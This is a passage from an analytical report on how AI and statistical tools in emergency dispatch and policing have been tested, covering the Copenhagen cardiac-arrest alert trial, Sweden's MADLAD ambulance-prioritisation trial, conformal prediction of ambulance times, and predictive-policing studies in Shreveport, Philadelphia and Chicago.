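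Wilding and Burgess report in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted* that Avon and Somerset Police, in south-west England, built at least 23 models in-house. The force released more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 of them. A model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for over three years. The force said that it had never deployed that model, and that an automated process had kept scoring it on an old file. Scores from an unchanging file cannot reveal drift, and apparently nobody was reading them closely enough to switch the process off.

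The model behind the force's Offender Management App did better, according to the same records. It found about a third of those who went on to offend, and about three-quarters of the people it flagged did offend. (Wilding and Burgess wrote partly for Liberty Investigates, whose parent organisation supports a man's legal challenge over the app.)

Two other models scored children in Bristol for the risk of exploitation, originally using both police and council records. The police force stopped using Bristol council's data when it wanted to cover a wider area. Council staff then found that children they knew to be vulnerable were missing from the results. Validating the original models would not have shown whether the new ones worked, because a test result applies only to the inputs that analysts tested.

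### Checking call-takers in Nashville

The Nashville training simulator, built with Vanderbilt University and never used on live calls, assesses what a trainee said in a completed conversation. This is easier than predicting events that may or may not appear in the records, as police models do. Chen and Ma tested the part that marks trainees by running it on 1,244 real past calls and comparing its assessments with those of experts.

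Giving a language model the transcript and all the rules, then asking what the call-taker missed, worked badly on long inputs. In an early experiment, Llama 3.2, a general-purpose model, solved 78% of cases when the transcript and rules totalled 1,800 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), but 42% when they totalled 3,000. The model had to find the relevant moment, work out which rules applied, track the order of events and reach a verdict, all in one answer.

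The Nashville team split up that work. With the emergency centre's staff, the researchers translated the simulator's 1,651 protocol requirements into *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for rules about what must happen and when. The language model answers only narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether the call-taker asked for the address in a given part of the call. The basic check looks like this:

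$$\text{DETECT}(\omega, a) = \Diamond_{[0,T]}\big(\omega(t) \models a\big)$$

Here $\omega$ is the conversation, $a$ is an action such as "ask address", and the diamond means "at some turn between 0 and $T$". The language model checks whether a particular turn contains the action. Ordinary software applies the time limit and any conditions, so the language model cannot omit them. For example, one rule requires CPR instructions if the patient is not breathing normally.

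This version agreed with the experts in 94.3% to 95.9% of assessments. The best language model alone agreed in 87.8%, even with worked examples, step-by-step reasoning and a search of the rules, so this version had less than half as many disagreements. The design also makes mistakes easier to trace. If a trainee disputes a mark, a supervisor can see which question the model answered wrongly or which rule the staff wrote badly.

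Agreement figures should also be compared with a base rate. If call-takers met 85% of requirements, a program that marked every requirement as met would agree with the experts 85% of the time. A fuller test would report how many of the unmet requirements the tool caught. The centre's own staff also helped write the rules and took part in the evaluation, so another city's experts might agree with the tool less often.

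Reviewers checked recordings of the tool in use and found that 28% of the "system errors" trainees reported were the trainees' own mistakes. One trainee had asked for an address but not verified it, and believed the software had failed to give credit. If the developers had changed the software in response to every complaint, they would have made the marking worse. The study does not show whether people who train on the simulator handle real emergencies better.

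### Testing stated uncertainty

Some tools give a probability or a range, and a test can check whether these match actual outcomes. In the withdrawn MSV results for the West Midlands, fewer than one in five people with a score of 60% or more went on to face a charge, so an officer who read "60%" as a probability would have greatly overestimated the risk.

Abid, Holmgren and colleagues (2026), researchers in Sweden, tested uncertainty estimates for ambulance travel times. Their paper, *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Emergency Medical Dispatch*, gives an example of why these estimates matter. One ambulance is expected in 10 minutes, give or take 5, and another in 11 minutes, give or take 1. If the patient needs help within 12 minutes, the second may be the safer choice, but a dispatcher who sees only "10" and "11" would send the first.

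The researchers, from Malmö University and the Skåne region in southern Sweden, used ambulance trips from 2020 and 2021. Their model is closest to one built with a partner, though the study involved no dispatchers. They trained a neural network on 70% of the trips and set aside 15% for calibration and 15% for the final test. On the calibration trips, they measured how far each estimate $f(x_i)$ was from the real travel time $y_i$, and sorted the errors by size:

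$$\hat{q} = \text{the } \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil\text{-th smallest of } |y_i - f(x_i)|$$

For a 90% range, $\alpha$ is 0.1. With about 3,100 calibration trips, $\hat{q}$ is roughly the 2,800th smallest error, which was 8.8 minutes. The tool adds this margin to each new estimate and subtracts it to get the ends of the range. This method, called *conformal prediction*, does not require the errors to follow a particular distribution, but it assumes that new trips resemble the calibration trips.

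The actual trip time fell within the predicted range on 89.1% of test trips, close to the 90% target. But for the longest quarter of trips, the figure was only about 83%, because a fixed margin is too wide for short trips and too narrow for long ones. A second method, which widens the range when a trip is harder to predict, stayed between 88.9% and 91.6% for every quarter of trips, though its ranges were about three minutes wider on average. A service that checked only the overall figure would have had little reason to choose the second method.

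The study has two weaknesses as a guide to live use. Abid and colleagues split the trips at random, so they did not test whether a margin from one year would hold in the next. They also removed trips with an average speed below 5 or above 150 km/h, and trips between facilities with the same map coordinates. This cut the number of trips from 22,360 to 20,738 and reduced the average error from 4.83 to 4.42 minutes. Most of the extreme speeds probably come from crews pressing a button late. But the speed filter depends on how long the trip took, which nobody knows when the ambulance leaves. If some of those trips were real delays, the cleaning removed the cases a dispatcher would most want the range to cover.

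Only 11% of the remaining trips were emergencies, so the final test included about 350 of them. A service that wanted the ranges mainly for cardiac arrests would need to test more emergency trips before relying on the result.

### What staff will do with the output

Past records cannot show what a dispatcher would have done with a prediction she never saw. She might have sent the ambulance with the more certain arrival time, ignored the range, or lost several seconds trying to interpret it. Abid and colleagues say a next step is to study how the estimates affect dispatchers and patients. Similarly, the comparison of 13 in 29 with 24 in 65 could not show how officers would have treated the people flagged, or whether visits from officers would have prevented violence. If a visit did prevent an offence, later records would count the prediction as a false alarm.

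Accounts from Bristol differ on how much the children's scores mattered. The former head of the team that ran the database told Wilding and Burgess that staff never relied on them, while a researcher who has studied the project believes the scores seriously affected some young people. One council worker used to go through the 30 names on the list, emailing colleagues and checking the details, but "kind of stopped doing that" because it took so much time.

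## Randomised trials in ambulance dispatch

A randomised trial can show whether people make better decisions with a tool than without it. Chance determines which cases get the tool's advice, so if the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the advice is the likely cause. Such trials are rare in emergency dispatch. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) reports a search for studies published between January 2021 and August 2026. The search found 18, of which only two were randomised trials. One took place in Copenhagen, and the other, in central Sweden, tested the tool that helps dispatchers choose between waiting patients.

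### Copenhagen: a warning during the call

When someone's heart stops, the chance of survival falls by roughly 10% for every minute without resuscitation. Copenhagen's emergency medical service was failing to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests during the call, and those callers got no CPR instructions. The service's nurses and paramedics both question callers and send ambulances, so "dispatcher" covers both jobs here.

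The service worked with Corti, a Danish start-up, which built a model from the service's own recordings of calls in 2014. *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) reports that off-the-shelf speech software had worked badly with poor sound and distressed callers. In Corti's system, one neural network turns the conversation into text, and a second program uses the text to estimate the probability of a cardiac arrest, updating it every second. The probability rises if the caller says the patient is unconscious, and again if the caller mentions blue lips. Once it passes a set threshold, an alert appears on the dispatcher's screen. An earlier version also used background sounds, because gasping breaths are a strong sign of cardiac arrest. But passing buses and chairs scraping the floor set off false alarms, so the final version used only the words.

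*Machine learning as a supportive tool to recognize cardiac arrest* (Blomberg, Folke and colleagues, 2019) tested the model on records of 108,607 calls from 2014, including 918 cardiac arrests. The model flagged 84.1% of the arrests, while the dispatchers had recognised 72.5% at the time. Its median time to flag an arrest was 44 seconds, ten seconds faster than the dispatchers' median.

*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest* (Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2021) describes the trial, which ran from September 2018 to December 2019. Whenever the model flagged a call as a possible cardiac arrest, the researchers randomised whether the dispatcher would see the alert. They randomised 5,242 calls, then excluded those that Denmark's cardiac arrest registry did not confirm as arrests, those where somebody had already started CPR, and a few other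 kinds, which left 654.

Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests when they saw the alert (296 of 318) and 90.5% when they did not (304 of 336). If the alerts had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 15 times in 100 (P = .15). In both groups, dispatchers took an average of 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest. They started CPR instructions in 64.8% of calls with the alert and 61.9% without it, a difference that chance could also explain.

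The trial was too small to show whether the alerts helped. Its counts are compatible with anything from a loss of about two percentage points to a gain of about seven. It would have needed roughly 3,500 confirmed cardiac arrests, more than five times as many as it had, for an 80% chance of confirming a gain of 2.6 points.

Across all the calls it processed, the model had a sensitivity of 85.0%, against 77.5% for the dispatchers. One reason the trial showed only a small gain is that it included just the arrests the model had flagged. Dispatchers and the model tended to miss the same patients, so the flagged arrests were easier to recognise, and dispatchers recognised nine in ten of them unaided. Even if dispatchers had acted on every alert, recognition could have risen by only 9.5 points, less than the ten-point difference the researchers had assumed when choosing the size of the trial.

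### Why four in five alerts were wrong

The model's specificity was 97.4%, but only 17.8% of its alerts were correct because cardiac arrests were rare. They accounted for 1,110 of the 169,049 calls it processed in the trial (0.66%).

$$\text{True alerts} = 0.850 \times 1{,}110 \approx 944$$

$$\text{False alerts} = (1 - 0.974) \times (169{,}049 - 1{,}110) \approx 4{,}366$$

$$\text{Precision} = \frac{944}{944 + 4{,}366} \approx 17.8\%$$

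The model wrongly flagged only 2.6% of the other calls, but there were 151 other calls for every arrest. (The trial counted 5,847 flagged calls, about 540 more than this sum gives. The accuracy figures presumably leave out some kinds of call, such as arrests that happened in front of an ambulance crew.)

When dispatchers themselves suspected a cardiac arrest, they were right 55.8% of the time. Their specificity was 99.6%, slightly higher than the model's, which meant they raised less than a sixth as many false alarms. If Corti had raised the model's specificity to 99% without losing sensitivity, precision would have doubled to 36%. Raising sensitivity would have helped much less, since even a model that caught every arrest would have been right in only about one alert in five.

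Copenhagen had about 65 dispatchers. On average, each saw about 40 alerts in 16 months, and about seven were correct. That is very little experience for learning when to trust a tool, especially if the correct alerts mostly concern cardiac arrests the dispatcher has already recognised.

The false alerts were less wasteful than one would expect from the precision alone. In about 2,760 of the 4,283 that were randomised, the dispatcher sent the full cardiac arrest response anyway, presumably because the patient seemed gravely ill in some other way. If dispatchers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more full responses, or 28 for each extra arrest recognised. Ambulance journeys with lights and sirens would have increased by 2.7%. Fewer than one in ten people generally survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital, so recognising the 54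 might have saved a handful of lives. A service with ambulances to spare could reasonably accept the extra responses, but one that regularly runs out would have to consider the delays to other patients.

### A server that was too small

Copenhagen received 226,130 calls during the trial, but the model did not analyse 57,081 of them, about a quarter, because the server was too small and kept going down. The downtime affected cardiac arrests and other calls equally, so it did not bias the comparison, and the researchers extended the trial to make up for it.

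Unprocessed calls would matter a great deal in regular use. If the model processes 74.7% of calls and flags 85.0% of the arrests among them, it flags about 64% of all arrests, which is fewer than the dispatchers recognised without it. A test on past records would not reveal this fault, because analysts can rerun a recording once the server recovers.

The service began using the tool regularly in autumn 2020, before the trial's results were published in January 2021. Zicari and colleagues, whose team included two of the trial's researchers, also learned that the tool had no CE mark as a medical device. They reproduced the trial's findings from anonymised data but could not test the model itself because it belonged to Corti. Lee and colleagues report that a later study of the tool's errors found that 17.1% of its alerts were correct, so false alarms were no less common than before. That study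 linked missed cardiac arrests to misleading descriptions of symptoms, reports that the patient was breathing normally, and language barriers. Corti had trained the model only on Danish, whereas some dispatchers could also understand callers who spoke English or German.

Public descriptions of the project relied on results from past records. The European Union gave Corti €1.44 million for the tool, in a project that ran over almost the same dates as the trial. In *Artificial Intelligence for Emergency Medical Services*, on the EU's research project database CORDIS, Corti promised to raise recognition from 73.9% to 95%, save almost three minutes on average and earn €86.7 million in five years. In the trial, dispatchers would have saved about 20 seconds even if they had obeyed every correct alert.

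The closing summary, CORDIS's *Artificial intelligence detects cardiac arrest in emergency calls*, credits the software with having "reduced the amount of undetected cardiac arrests by 43 %" and mentions pilots in Copenhagen and Seattle. The 43% almost certainly comes from the 2014 recordings, where dispatchers had missed 253 arrests and the model missed 146. No dispatcher saw an alert during those calls, so the software did not reduce the number of missed arrests. A fire chief reading the summary could easily mistake the figure for a result from live use.

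### Two patients and one ambulance

The Swedish trial, MADLAD, took place in the dispatch centres for Uppsala and Västmanland, which together served 499,000 people with 32 ambulances at peak hours. University and hospital researchers built the tool on their open-source platform, openTriage, so it too was built with a partner. Its score is a weighted sum of the probabilities of four events, such as transport with lights and sirens.

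All the patients in the trial had low-priority calls. The centres normally keep an ambulance free for the most urgent calls, so queues form mainly among patients whom a nurse has judged able to wait. When an ambulance became free and at least two such patients were waiting, the dispatcher used the software to compare them. With equal probability, the software either marked the patient with the highest score or stored the scores without displaying them. Dispatchers left out cases where something other than illness would settle the choice, for example if one patient was much closer or was lying outdoors in the cold.

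The researchers judged each choice by the patients' National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which adds up points for abnormal breathing, oxygen level, blood pressure, pulse, temperature and consciousness. They counted a choice as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest NEWS, or one tied for it. The crews who measured the vital signs did not know whether the dispatcher had seen the tool's advice.

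NEWS is a better measure than the four events the model predicts, because those events partly reflect staff decisions. A test based on them would also favour the model, which learned to predict them, over dispatchers, who may judge need differently. NEWS has gaps too, since a patient with severe pain or a dangerous medical history can have normal vital signs.

Dispatchers chose correctly in 68.3% of comparisons with the tool and 62.5% without it, so the tool led to one more correct choice in every 17 comparisons. The odds ratio was 1.28 (95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.63, p = 0.047), where the odds are the correct choices divided by the incorrect ones and a ratio of 1 would mean no difference. Random choice would have been correct in 55.7% of comparisons, about seven points below dispatchers alone and nearly 13 below dispatchers with the tool.

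At the first site, Spangler and colleagues also compared choices using the four events themselves and found a similar improvement, from 63.0% to 69.6%. In another planned comparison, the patient who went first had a NEWS 1.08 points higher than the others with the tool and 0.62 points higher without it, but chance could explain this difference (p = 0.086).

Decisions were also faster with the tool. The median time between pressing the button and sending the ambulance was 96 seconds, compared with 202 seconds without it. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the reason for the gap is unclear. The mark may have settled long discussions sooner, or dispatchers may have consulted the nurses less carefully once they had an answer on the screen.

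The researchers retrained the model twice with newer data and changed nothing else. The first update, in December 2021, dealt with early signs of decay, and the second came in June 2024, when Västmanland joined. They found no measurable drift after either update, even though the two were 30 months apart. This is encouraging for an agency that cannot retrain every few months, but nobody would have known about the early decay without the monitoring committee.

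### How firm the Swedish result is

The researchers stopped short of their planned 1,500 comparisons because they needed to include the study in a doctoral thesis, which made the result less precise. Stopping early can also bias a trial if researchers stop when they like the results. That seems unlikely here because the reason was administrative and the team wrote the code for its main analyses before extracting the outcomes.

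Even the planned 1,500 comparisons may have been too few. A pilot suggested that dispatchers would be right 65.3% of the time and the model 70.3%. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting that difference requires about 1,370 comparisons in each group, or more than 2,700 in total. With 1,500 in total, the trial would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting it.

The software also split the comparisons unevenly, assigning 969 to the group with advice and 876 to the group without it. If each group were equally likely, a gap at least this large would occur only about three times in 100. Spangler and colleagues suspect that dispatchers who got no advice sometimes tried again. They had expected this and programmed the software to give the same patients the same result, but a dispatcher could get a new draw by adding another patient. They excluded 350 comparisons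 because no ambulance left before the next draw with the same patients, and 200 of these had been assigned to the group without advice.

Repeated draws suggest that dispatchers wanted the tool's advice, which is encouraging, but they could also have biased the trial. If dispatchers drew again mainly when a choice was hard, the group without advice would have lost some of its hardest cases, and the trial would have underestimated the tool's benefit. Other patterns could have led it to overestimate the benefit. Patients in the two groups had similar ages, sexes and vital signs, so any bias is probably small, but nobody can measure it.

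Missing data was a further problem, as between 4% and 5% of patients lacked a vital sign even after the researchers had searched hospital records. They filled these gaps using *multiple imputation*, in which software draws plausible values from similar patients, repeats the process several times and combines the results. The draws depend on a starting number called the random seed, and the researchers note that changing it could move the p value from just below 0.05 to just above it.

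The choice of seed therefore determines whether the result is statistically significant, but it has little effect on the estimate of about six points. The interval, which runs from no benefit to a substantial one, is more informative than the significance label. Lee and colleagues rated the trial at high risk of bias and the Copenhagen trial as raising "some concerns". The Swedish researchers were also testing a tool they had built, though they published their code and described most of these weaknesses themselves.

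Neither trial established whether patients did better. A correct choice in MADLAD means the sicker of two low-priority patients got the first ambulance, and many of these patients would probably have been fine either way. According to Zicari and colleagues, a trial of patient outcomes in Copenhagen would have taken about eight years or required several centres.

### Whether staff follow advice, and why

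Swedish dispatchers sent the ambulance to the patient the tool recommended in 80.9% of comparisons when they could see its advice. That figure overstates the tool's influence, because dispatchers who could not see the advice chose the same patient in 54.0% of comparisons. If the advice never led dispatchers to reject a patient they would otherwise have chosen, it changed their choice in almost six out of ten cases where they would have chosen someone else.

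If the nurses had followed the tool every time, 72.2% of their choices would have been correct as measured by NEWS, instead of 68.3%. Overruling it therefore made their choices less accurate on average by that measure. However, sending the ambulance to a frightened patient with normal vital signs would count as a mistake under NEWS, even though the nurse may have had good reasons.

Dispatchers also followed the tool's advice about as often when it was less confident. The model's choice was right in 78.5% of cases marked red, for high confidence, and 67.4% of those marked orange. Dispatchers followed it in 81.7% of red cases and 80.3% of orange ones. They may not have known how much the model's accuracy differed between the two colours. This matters for oversight because laws and agencies often rely on staff to catch a tool's errors.

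Dispatchers may also have become less likely to follow the tool over time. The odds that they followed it fell by an estimated 2% a month, which Spangler and colleagues treat as no evidence of change because the p value was 0.07. A real decline at that rate would roughly halve the odds over three years, so a service that keeps such a tool should continue to measure how often staff follow it.

The Copenhagen evidence on whether staff followed the alerts is weaker than later accounts suggest. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on whether such tools should give reasons for their output, states that dispatchers "rarely adequately acted" on alerts. Yet dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the cardiac arrests for which they saw an alert. The clearest sign that they disregarded alerts comes from the other 22 calls, in which they saw an alert but failed to recognise the arrest. Most of the remaining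 alerts were false, and dispatchers were right to disregard those. A fairer conclusion is that the alerts made little measurable difference to what dispatchers did.

| | Copenhagen | Uppsala and Västmanland |
|---|---|---|
| When the advice appears | During the call, without a request | When the dispatcher presses a button |
| What following it involves | More questions to the caller, and perhaps a full emergency response | Sending an ambulance that has to go to someone anyway |
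| How often the advice is right | 17.8% of alerts | 72.2% of comparisons |
| Staff without the advice | Recognised 90.5% of flagged arrests | Chose correctly in 62.5% of comparisons |
| Staff with the advice | Recognised 93.1% | Chose correctly in 68.3% |

Every explanation of why the results differed, including those below, is conjecture. Hildt (2025) notes in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* that no empirical study has investigated the Copenhagen dispatchers' reasons.

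False alarms are probably the best explanation. A dispatcher who has seen four false alerts out of five has good reason to give the sixth little weight. The Swedish tool could pick the wrong patient but could not raise a false alarm, and dispatchers rarely found out straight away when a choice was wrong.

Timing may also have mattered. The Copenhagen alert appeared while the dispatcher was talking to someone in distress, and the protocol then required her to ask again whether the patient was conscious and breathing. In Sweden, the dispatcher asked for the advice when she had to decide. She was also choosing between two patients whose recorded details looked similar, so she may have welcomed anything that helped her choose.

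Several writers blame the lack of explanations. The Copenhagen alert gave no reasons or confidence level, so a dispatcher could only accept or ignore it. *To explain or not to explain?* proposes highlighting the words that triggered the alert. That might well help, but the Swedish tool did show its confidence, and dispatchers followed both colours equally. A dispatcher handling a cardiac arrest also has very little time to read explanations.

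Too little training may also explain why dispatchers ignored the alert. Copenhagen's dispatchers had four one-hour staff meetings about the tool and a month of practice in which they could see every alert. Blomberg and colleagues later wrote that they should have provided more education. Zicari and colleagues wonder whether the alert was too easy to ignore because dispatchers had helped to design it. A service could test any of these ideas cheaply by randomly assigning dispatchers to different versions of the alert. It could also ask them why they ignored it.

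### What a small agency could manage

MADLAD took 46 months to collect 1,245 usable comparisons, or about 27 a month. At the same rate per resident, a county of 50,000 people would need nearly 40 years, though somewhat less after allowing for the fact that Västmanland took part for only the last six months. By then the county would have replaced the tool, the dispatch software and most of the staff. A small agency cannot expect to run a trial like this alone, even with an equally good model and researchers willing to work for years.

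The design explains some of the delay. Dispatchers had to notice a suitable case and press the button when, by definition, they were short of ambulances. They entered only 4,207 patients into the draw, although 12,650 potentially eligible patients waited more than 30 minutes for an ambulance to be sent during the study. In Copenhagen the software entered calls automatically, and the trial collected 5,242 in 16 months. A study that covers ordinary calls can grow quickly. In a trial of video calls, which did not involve AI, dispatchers in one group were to use video in every emergency call. Veeva's *Dispatch of emergency call using video streaming compared with traditional telephone communication*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 20,539 participants for a four-month study period.

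Consent rules also reduced the number of comparisons in the trial. Sweden's ethics authority let the researchers inform patients by post afterwards, but each comparison needed every patient in it, so one patient's refusal removed the whole comparison. Refusals removed 250 of the remaining 1,495 comparisons, about one in six.

The outcome an agency measures has an even larger effect on how long a trial takes. Ambulance crews record a NEWS for almost every patient they meet, so each comparison in MADLAD gave a result. Cardiac arrests make up less than 1% of calls, and Copenhagen, with 1.8 million residents, had only 654 in its analysis. A small agency would need far longer to test cardiac arrest alerts than to test how it ranks patients.

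Agencies could run trials together. For example, ten counties with the same dispatch software could use the same randomisation method and combine their results. The Swedish code for both the tool and the analysis is public, which saves some of the work. The model is harder to share because it depends on a set of questions that only a few Swedish regions use. An agency that trains openTriage on other records will have a new model, and the Swedish result gives only a reason to hope that it will work. Each county would still need to check the accuracy of its own version, but a silent trial can measure that with fewer cases than a randomised trial would need.

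Moving a tool between countries is harder still. In 2018, Corti and the European Emergency Number Association (EENA) tried the cardiac arrest software in centres in France and Italy. EENA's *Detecting out-of-hospital cardiac arrest using artificial intelligence* mentions problems with data privacy and difficulty obtaining the necessary datasets. These problems must be solved before any trial can begin, and a county that cannot spare a lawyer or a data engineer may never solve them.

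### Newer studies with simulated calls

Lee and colleagues found no third randomised trial of AI in dispatch published by August 2026, but their search excluded conference papers and preprints, so it may have missed one. Eleven of the 18 studies they reviewed developed models from past records, and none of those 11 tested its model on data from elsewhere. Newer work continues in that direction. For example, *Stroke detection in medical emergency calls* (Iversen, Ihle-Hansen and colleagues, 2026) combines a retrospective analysis with an exploratory evaluation of a Norwegian model that was probably built with a partner.

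Simulated calls are a cheaper way to observe how people use a tool. *Impact of a Prototype Combining Recommender Functionality With Structured Documentation* (Fotland, 2026) describes a test at five Norwegian centres that handle urgent and less urgent medical calls. The tool, which researchers built with help from call-takers, suggests eight questions at a time and files the answers in a structured record. Twenty-two nurses handled the same 15 invented cases before and after they received the tool, with actors playing the callers. The calls took place in two separate weeks, five months apart, and produced 320 pairs to compare. Even a fairly small agency could organise a similar test.

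Raters who did not know which calls used the tool scored medical quality at an average of 6.83 out of 10 before the tool was introduced and 7.16 after. The improvement was small, and the study design probably overstates the tool's benefit. The nurses had already met every case once, and the developers had trained the tool on the same 15 cases, so its suggestions would probably be worse for a real caller with a different problem. Without randomisation, nobody can separate the tool's effect from that of five months of extra experience.

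The test also found harm that a study of the model alone would have missed. With the tool, nurses were worse at finding out where the patient was and at making sure the caller understood the decision and could act on it.

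## Field studies of police prediction

Police prediction tools rank either places or people. Researchers have studied both kinds during ordinary police work, much as others tested dispatch tools on live emergency calls. The police results are harder to interpret because an officer given a map or a list of names can respond in many ways, or not at all, whereas a dispatcher who follows a tool's advice sends an ambulance.

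A place-based tool divides a city into small squares, counts the incidents police have recorded in each, and estimates how much crime each will have over the next shift or month. Officers patrol the squares with the highest estimates. A person-based tool, such as Durham's HART or the withdrawn Most Serious Violence model, scores individuals using records about them. Officers may offer those people help, watch them, or visit them at home, as deputies did in Pasco County, Florida.

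### Shreveport's maps

Crime analysts at the police department in Shreveport, Louisiana, built a place-based tool in-house for a trial in 2012. The tool used a grid of squares 400 feet (about 120 metres) on a side, roughly a city block. The analysts used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, to predict whether each square would have a property crime in the coming month. Three of the seven inputs were counts of property crimes in the past six months, in the past 14 days, and in the same month a year before. The other four were vandalism, juvenile arrests, 911 calls about disorder, and whether anyone on probation or parole lived in the square.

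The maps showed squares with a predicted crime probability of 40% to 60% in orange and above 60% in red. In a test on records from late 2011, the coloured squares contained 48% of property crimes, according to RAND, an American research organisation that evaluated the project. That figure means little without the share of the map the coloured squares covered, because colouring every square would have captured all the crime. The probabilities were also much too high, as only 25% of red squares had a crime in a given month.

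For 29 weeks, three randomly chosen districts used these maps while three matched districts used ordinary maps of recent crime clusters. Both groups paid officers overtime for extra patrols. The trial therefore tested whether the predictive maps worked better than maps that almost any force can make.

Property crime fell by 11% in the districts with predictions and 7% in the others, compared with the same months of 2011. The difference was 16 crimes per district, plus or minus about 105. The trial could reliably have detected an effect only if crime in the prediction districts had fallen by about 30%.

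The districts also departed from the plan. Commanders never held the monthly meetings where they were supposed to agree on what officers would do in the coloured squares. In two districts under one commander, dedicated patrols stopped people for minor offences, such as walking in the road when there was a pavement, and asked them about local burglaries. Officers in the other district looked for truants and drug dealing between calls. Overtime fell from about 1,200 hours a month to just over 400.

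During the first four months, crime in the two districts with dedicated patrols fell by 35% relative to their matched districts. The patrols may have caused this, but RAND warns that crime in the two groups had diverged by as much several times in the previous five years, when no experiment was running.

Officers told the researchers that they already knew where the hot spots were, and the coloured squares on the maps changed little from month to month. The extra patrols cost 6% to 10% less in the prediction districts, mainly because officers there worked fewer hours. The force used leftover money to continue the patrols briefly after the trial. The analysts made the maps by hand, and RAND concluded that they could not have kept this up for much more than six months.

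### Philadelphia's patrol cars

Philadelphia tested HunchLab, a vendor's crime-forecasting product fitted to local data. Technical.ly reported that Azavea, a Philadelphia company, developed it with about $800,000 in federal grants and that Toledo and Tacoma had also bought it. *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment* (Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) mainly examined what kind of patrol would make such forecasts useful.

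HunchLab used gradient boosting, the same method as the Swedish ambulance tool. Its inputs included past crimes, the day of the week, the distance to the nearest school, the density of bus stops, and census data on incomes and rents. For each eight-hour shift, it selected three squares, each 500 feet on a side, in every police district.

The researchers randomly divided 20 districts into four groups of five:

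- In *awareness* districts, officers heard about the squares at the start of their shift.
- In *marked car* districts, a marked police car also patrolled the squares.
- In *unmarked car* districts, officers patrolled them in an unmarked car, often in plain clothes.
- In *control* districts, officers worked as usual without access to the forecasts.

The experiment covered property crime in the summer of 2015 and, after a new draw, violent crime the following winter.

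Districts with marked cars had 31% fewer property crimes in and around the squares than the control districts, but the 95% interval ran from a 73% fall to a 78% rise. The awareness and unmarked car districts had slightly more estimated property crime than the control districts, and these estimates were just as uncertain. Violent crime was higher in the awareness and marked car districts, but the control districts had only 24 violent crimes in and around the squares all winter, so a few incidents could have changed the result.

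Property crime was rare too. The control districts had 68 offences in these areas over the summer, about one per district per week. A 31% reduction would have prevented about 21 offences across five districts in three months. A chief would have to decide whether that justified taking five cars off other work every day.

Ratcliffe and colleagues also measured the forecasts with a *prediction accuracy index*, which compares the share of crime in the flagged area with the share of land it covers:

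$$\text{PAI} = \frac{n/N}{a/A}$$

Here $n$ is the number of crimes in the flagged area, $N$ is the number in the whole district, and $a$ and $A$ are the sizes of those two areas. In the control districts, the squares and the blocks around them covered 6.8% of the land and had 13.9% of the property crime, which gives an index of about 2. The forecasts were better than choosing places at random, and might have been better still without two of the experiment's rules. The software had to pick three squares even in quiet districts, and it had to vary its choices slightly because officers in another city had found it boring to keep returning to the same place.

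The control districts, unlike Shreveport's, did not use ordinary crime maps, so even a clear success would not have shown whether HunchLab was better than a map of last year's burglaries.

Azavea sold HunchLab in 2018 to ShotSpotter, a police technology firm now called SoundThinking. After the sale, the researchers could no longer get the log files that showed which variables had mattered for each type of crime. The product continued under new names. The Atlas of Surveillance's *Camden County Police Department* lists the New Jersey force as a user. *What is ResourceRouter?*, in the local Massachusetts newsletter Worcester Sucks, reports that SoundThinking bought the rival product PredPol in 2023.

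### Chicago's list of people

Chicago's Strategic Subject List was a person-based tool built with the Illinois Institute of Technology. *Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) evaluated the first version, which the police began using in March 2013.

That version estimated a person's risk of becoming a homicide victim from two numbers, the person's counts of direct and indirect links to homicide victims. If police once arrested Adam and Ben together, and someone later killed Ben, Adam has a direct link. If police had instead arrested Adam with Carl, and Carl with Ben, Adam would have an indirect link. The model counted links over five years and gave recent ones more weight.

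Police staff reviewed the scores, added their own intelligence, and put 426 people on the list. They sent the names to commanders in the city's 22 districts with almost no guidance on what to do. Most commanders told officers to visit the people on the list or speak to any they happened to see. The researchers observed 48 presentations at the department's management meetings, and in more than two-thirds nobody mentioned the list.

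Over the next year, Chicago had 405 homicide victims, three of whom were on the list. Even if police had saved all three, homicides would have fallen by less than 1%. A commentary reposted by the AI Incident Database estimates that a 5% fall would require a list ten times as accurate and prevention five times as effective.

The model identified people at unusually high risk, though very few of them were killed. About 0.7% of those on the list died by homicide that year, compared with 0.36% of 17,754 other people linked to a victim and 0.003% of residents with no criminal record.

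Saunders and colleagues estimated the list's effect by comparing the people on it with similar people who were not. They could do this because staff had left out some people with high scores, while quieter districts had listed people with lower ones. They detected no effect of being on the list on a person's chance of being shot or killed, but their estimates were very imprecise. The estimate for becoming a shooting victim was compatible with anything from a fall of about 60% to a rise of about 75%.

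People on the list were about 2.9 times as likely to be arrested for a shooting, although this result is based on only nine people. The police told the researchers that after a shooting, officers looked through the list for possible suspects. If that explains the arrests, officers were using a list of likely victims to find offenders. Saunders and colleagues suggest that using the list this way may have helped solve shootings. The arrest figures aren't enough to tell whether it did, because they don't show whether the police arrested the right people.

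The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department’s Predictive Risk Models* (2020) reports that the institute produced six versions of the model and that nearly 400,000 people had a score by 2018, because the later versions covered everyone arrested in the previous four years. By the time RAND published its evaluation of version 1, the department was using version 5. Nobody evaluated versions 2 to 5, and the scores were not updated from August 2016 to January 2019.

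The department ended the programme on 1 November 2019, a month after its federal funding ran out. The institute had still not given it the algorithm, so the department could not have continued alone. An agency that builds a tool with a partner should get a working copy, and learn to run it, well before the grant ends.

### How forecasts can feed themselves

Police records partly reflect where police go. If a forecast sends more officers to a neighbourhood, they may record more offences there, and those records then raise the next forecast.

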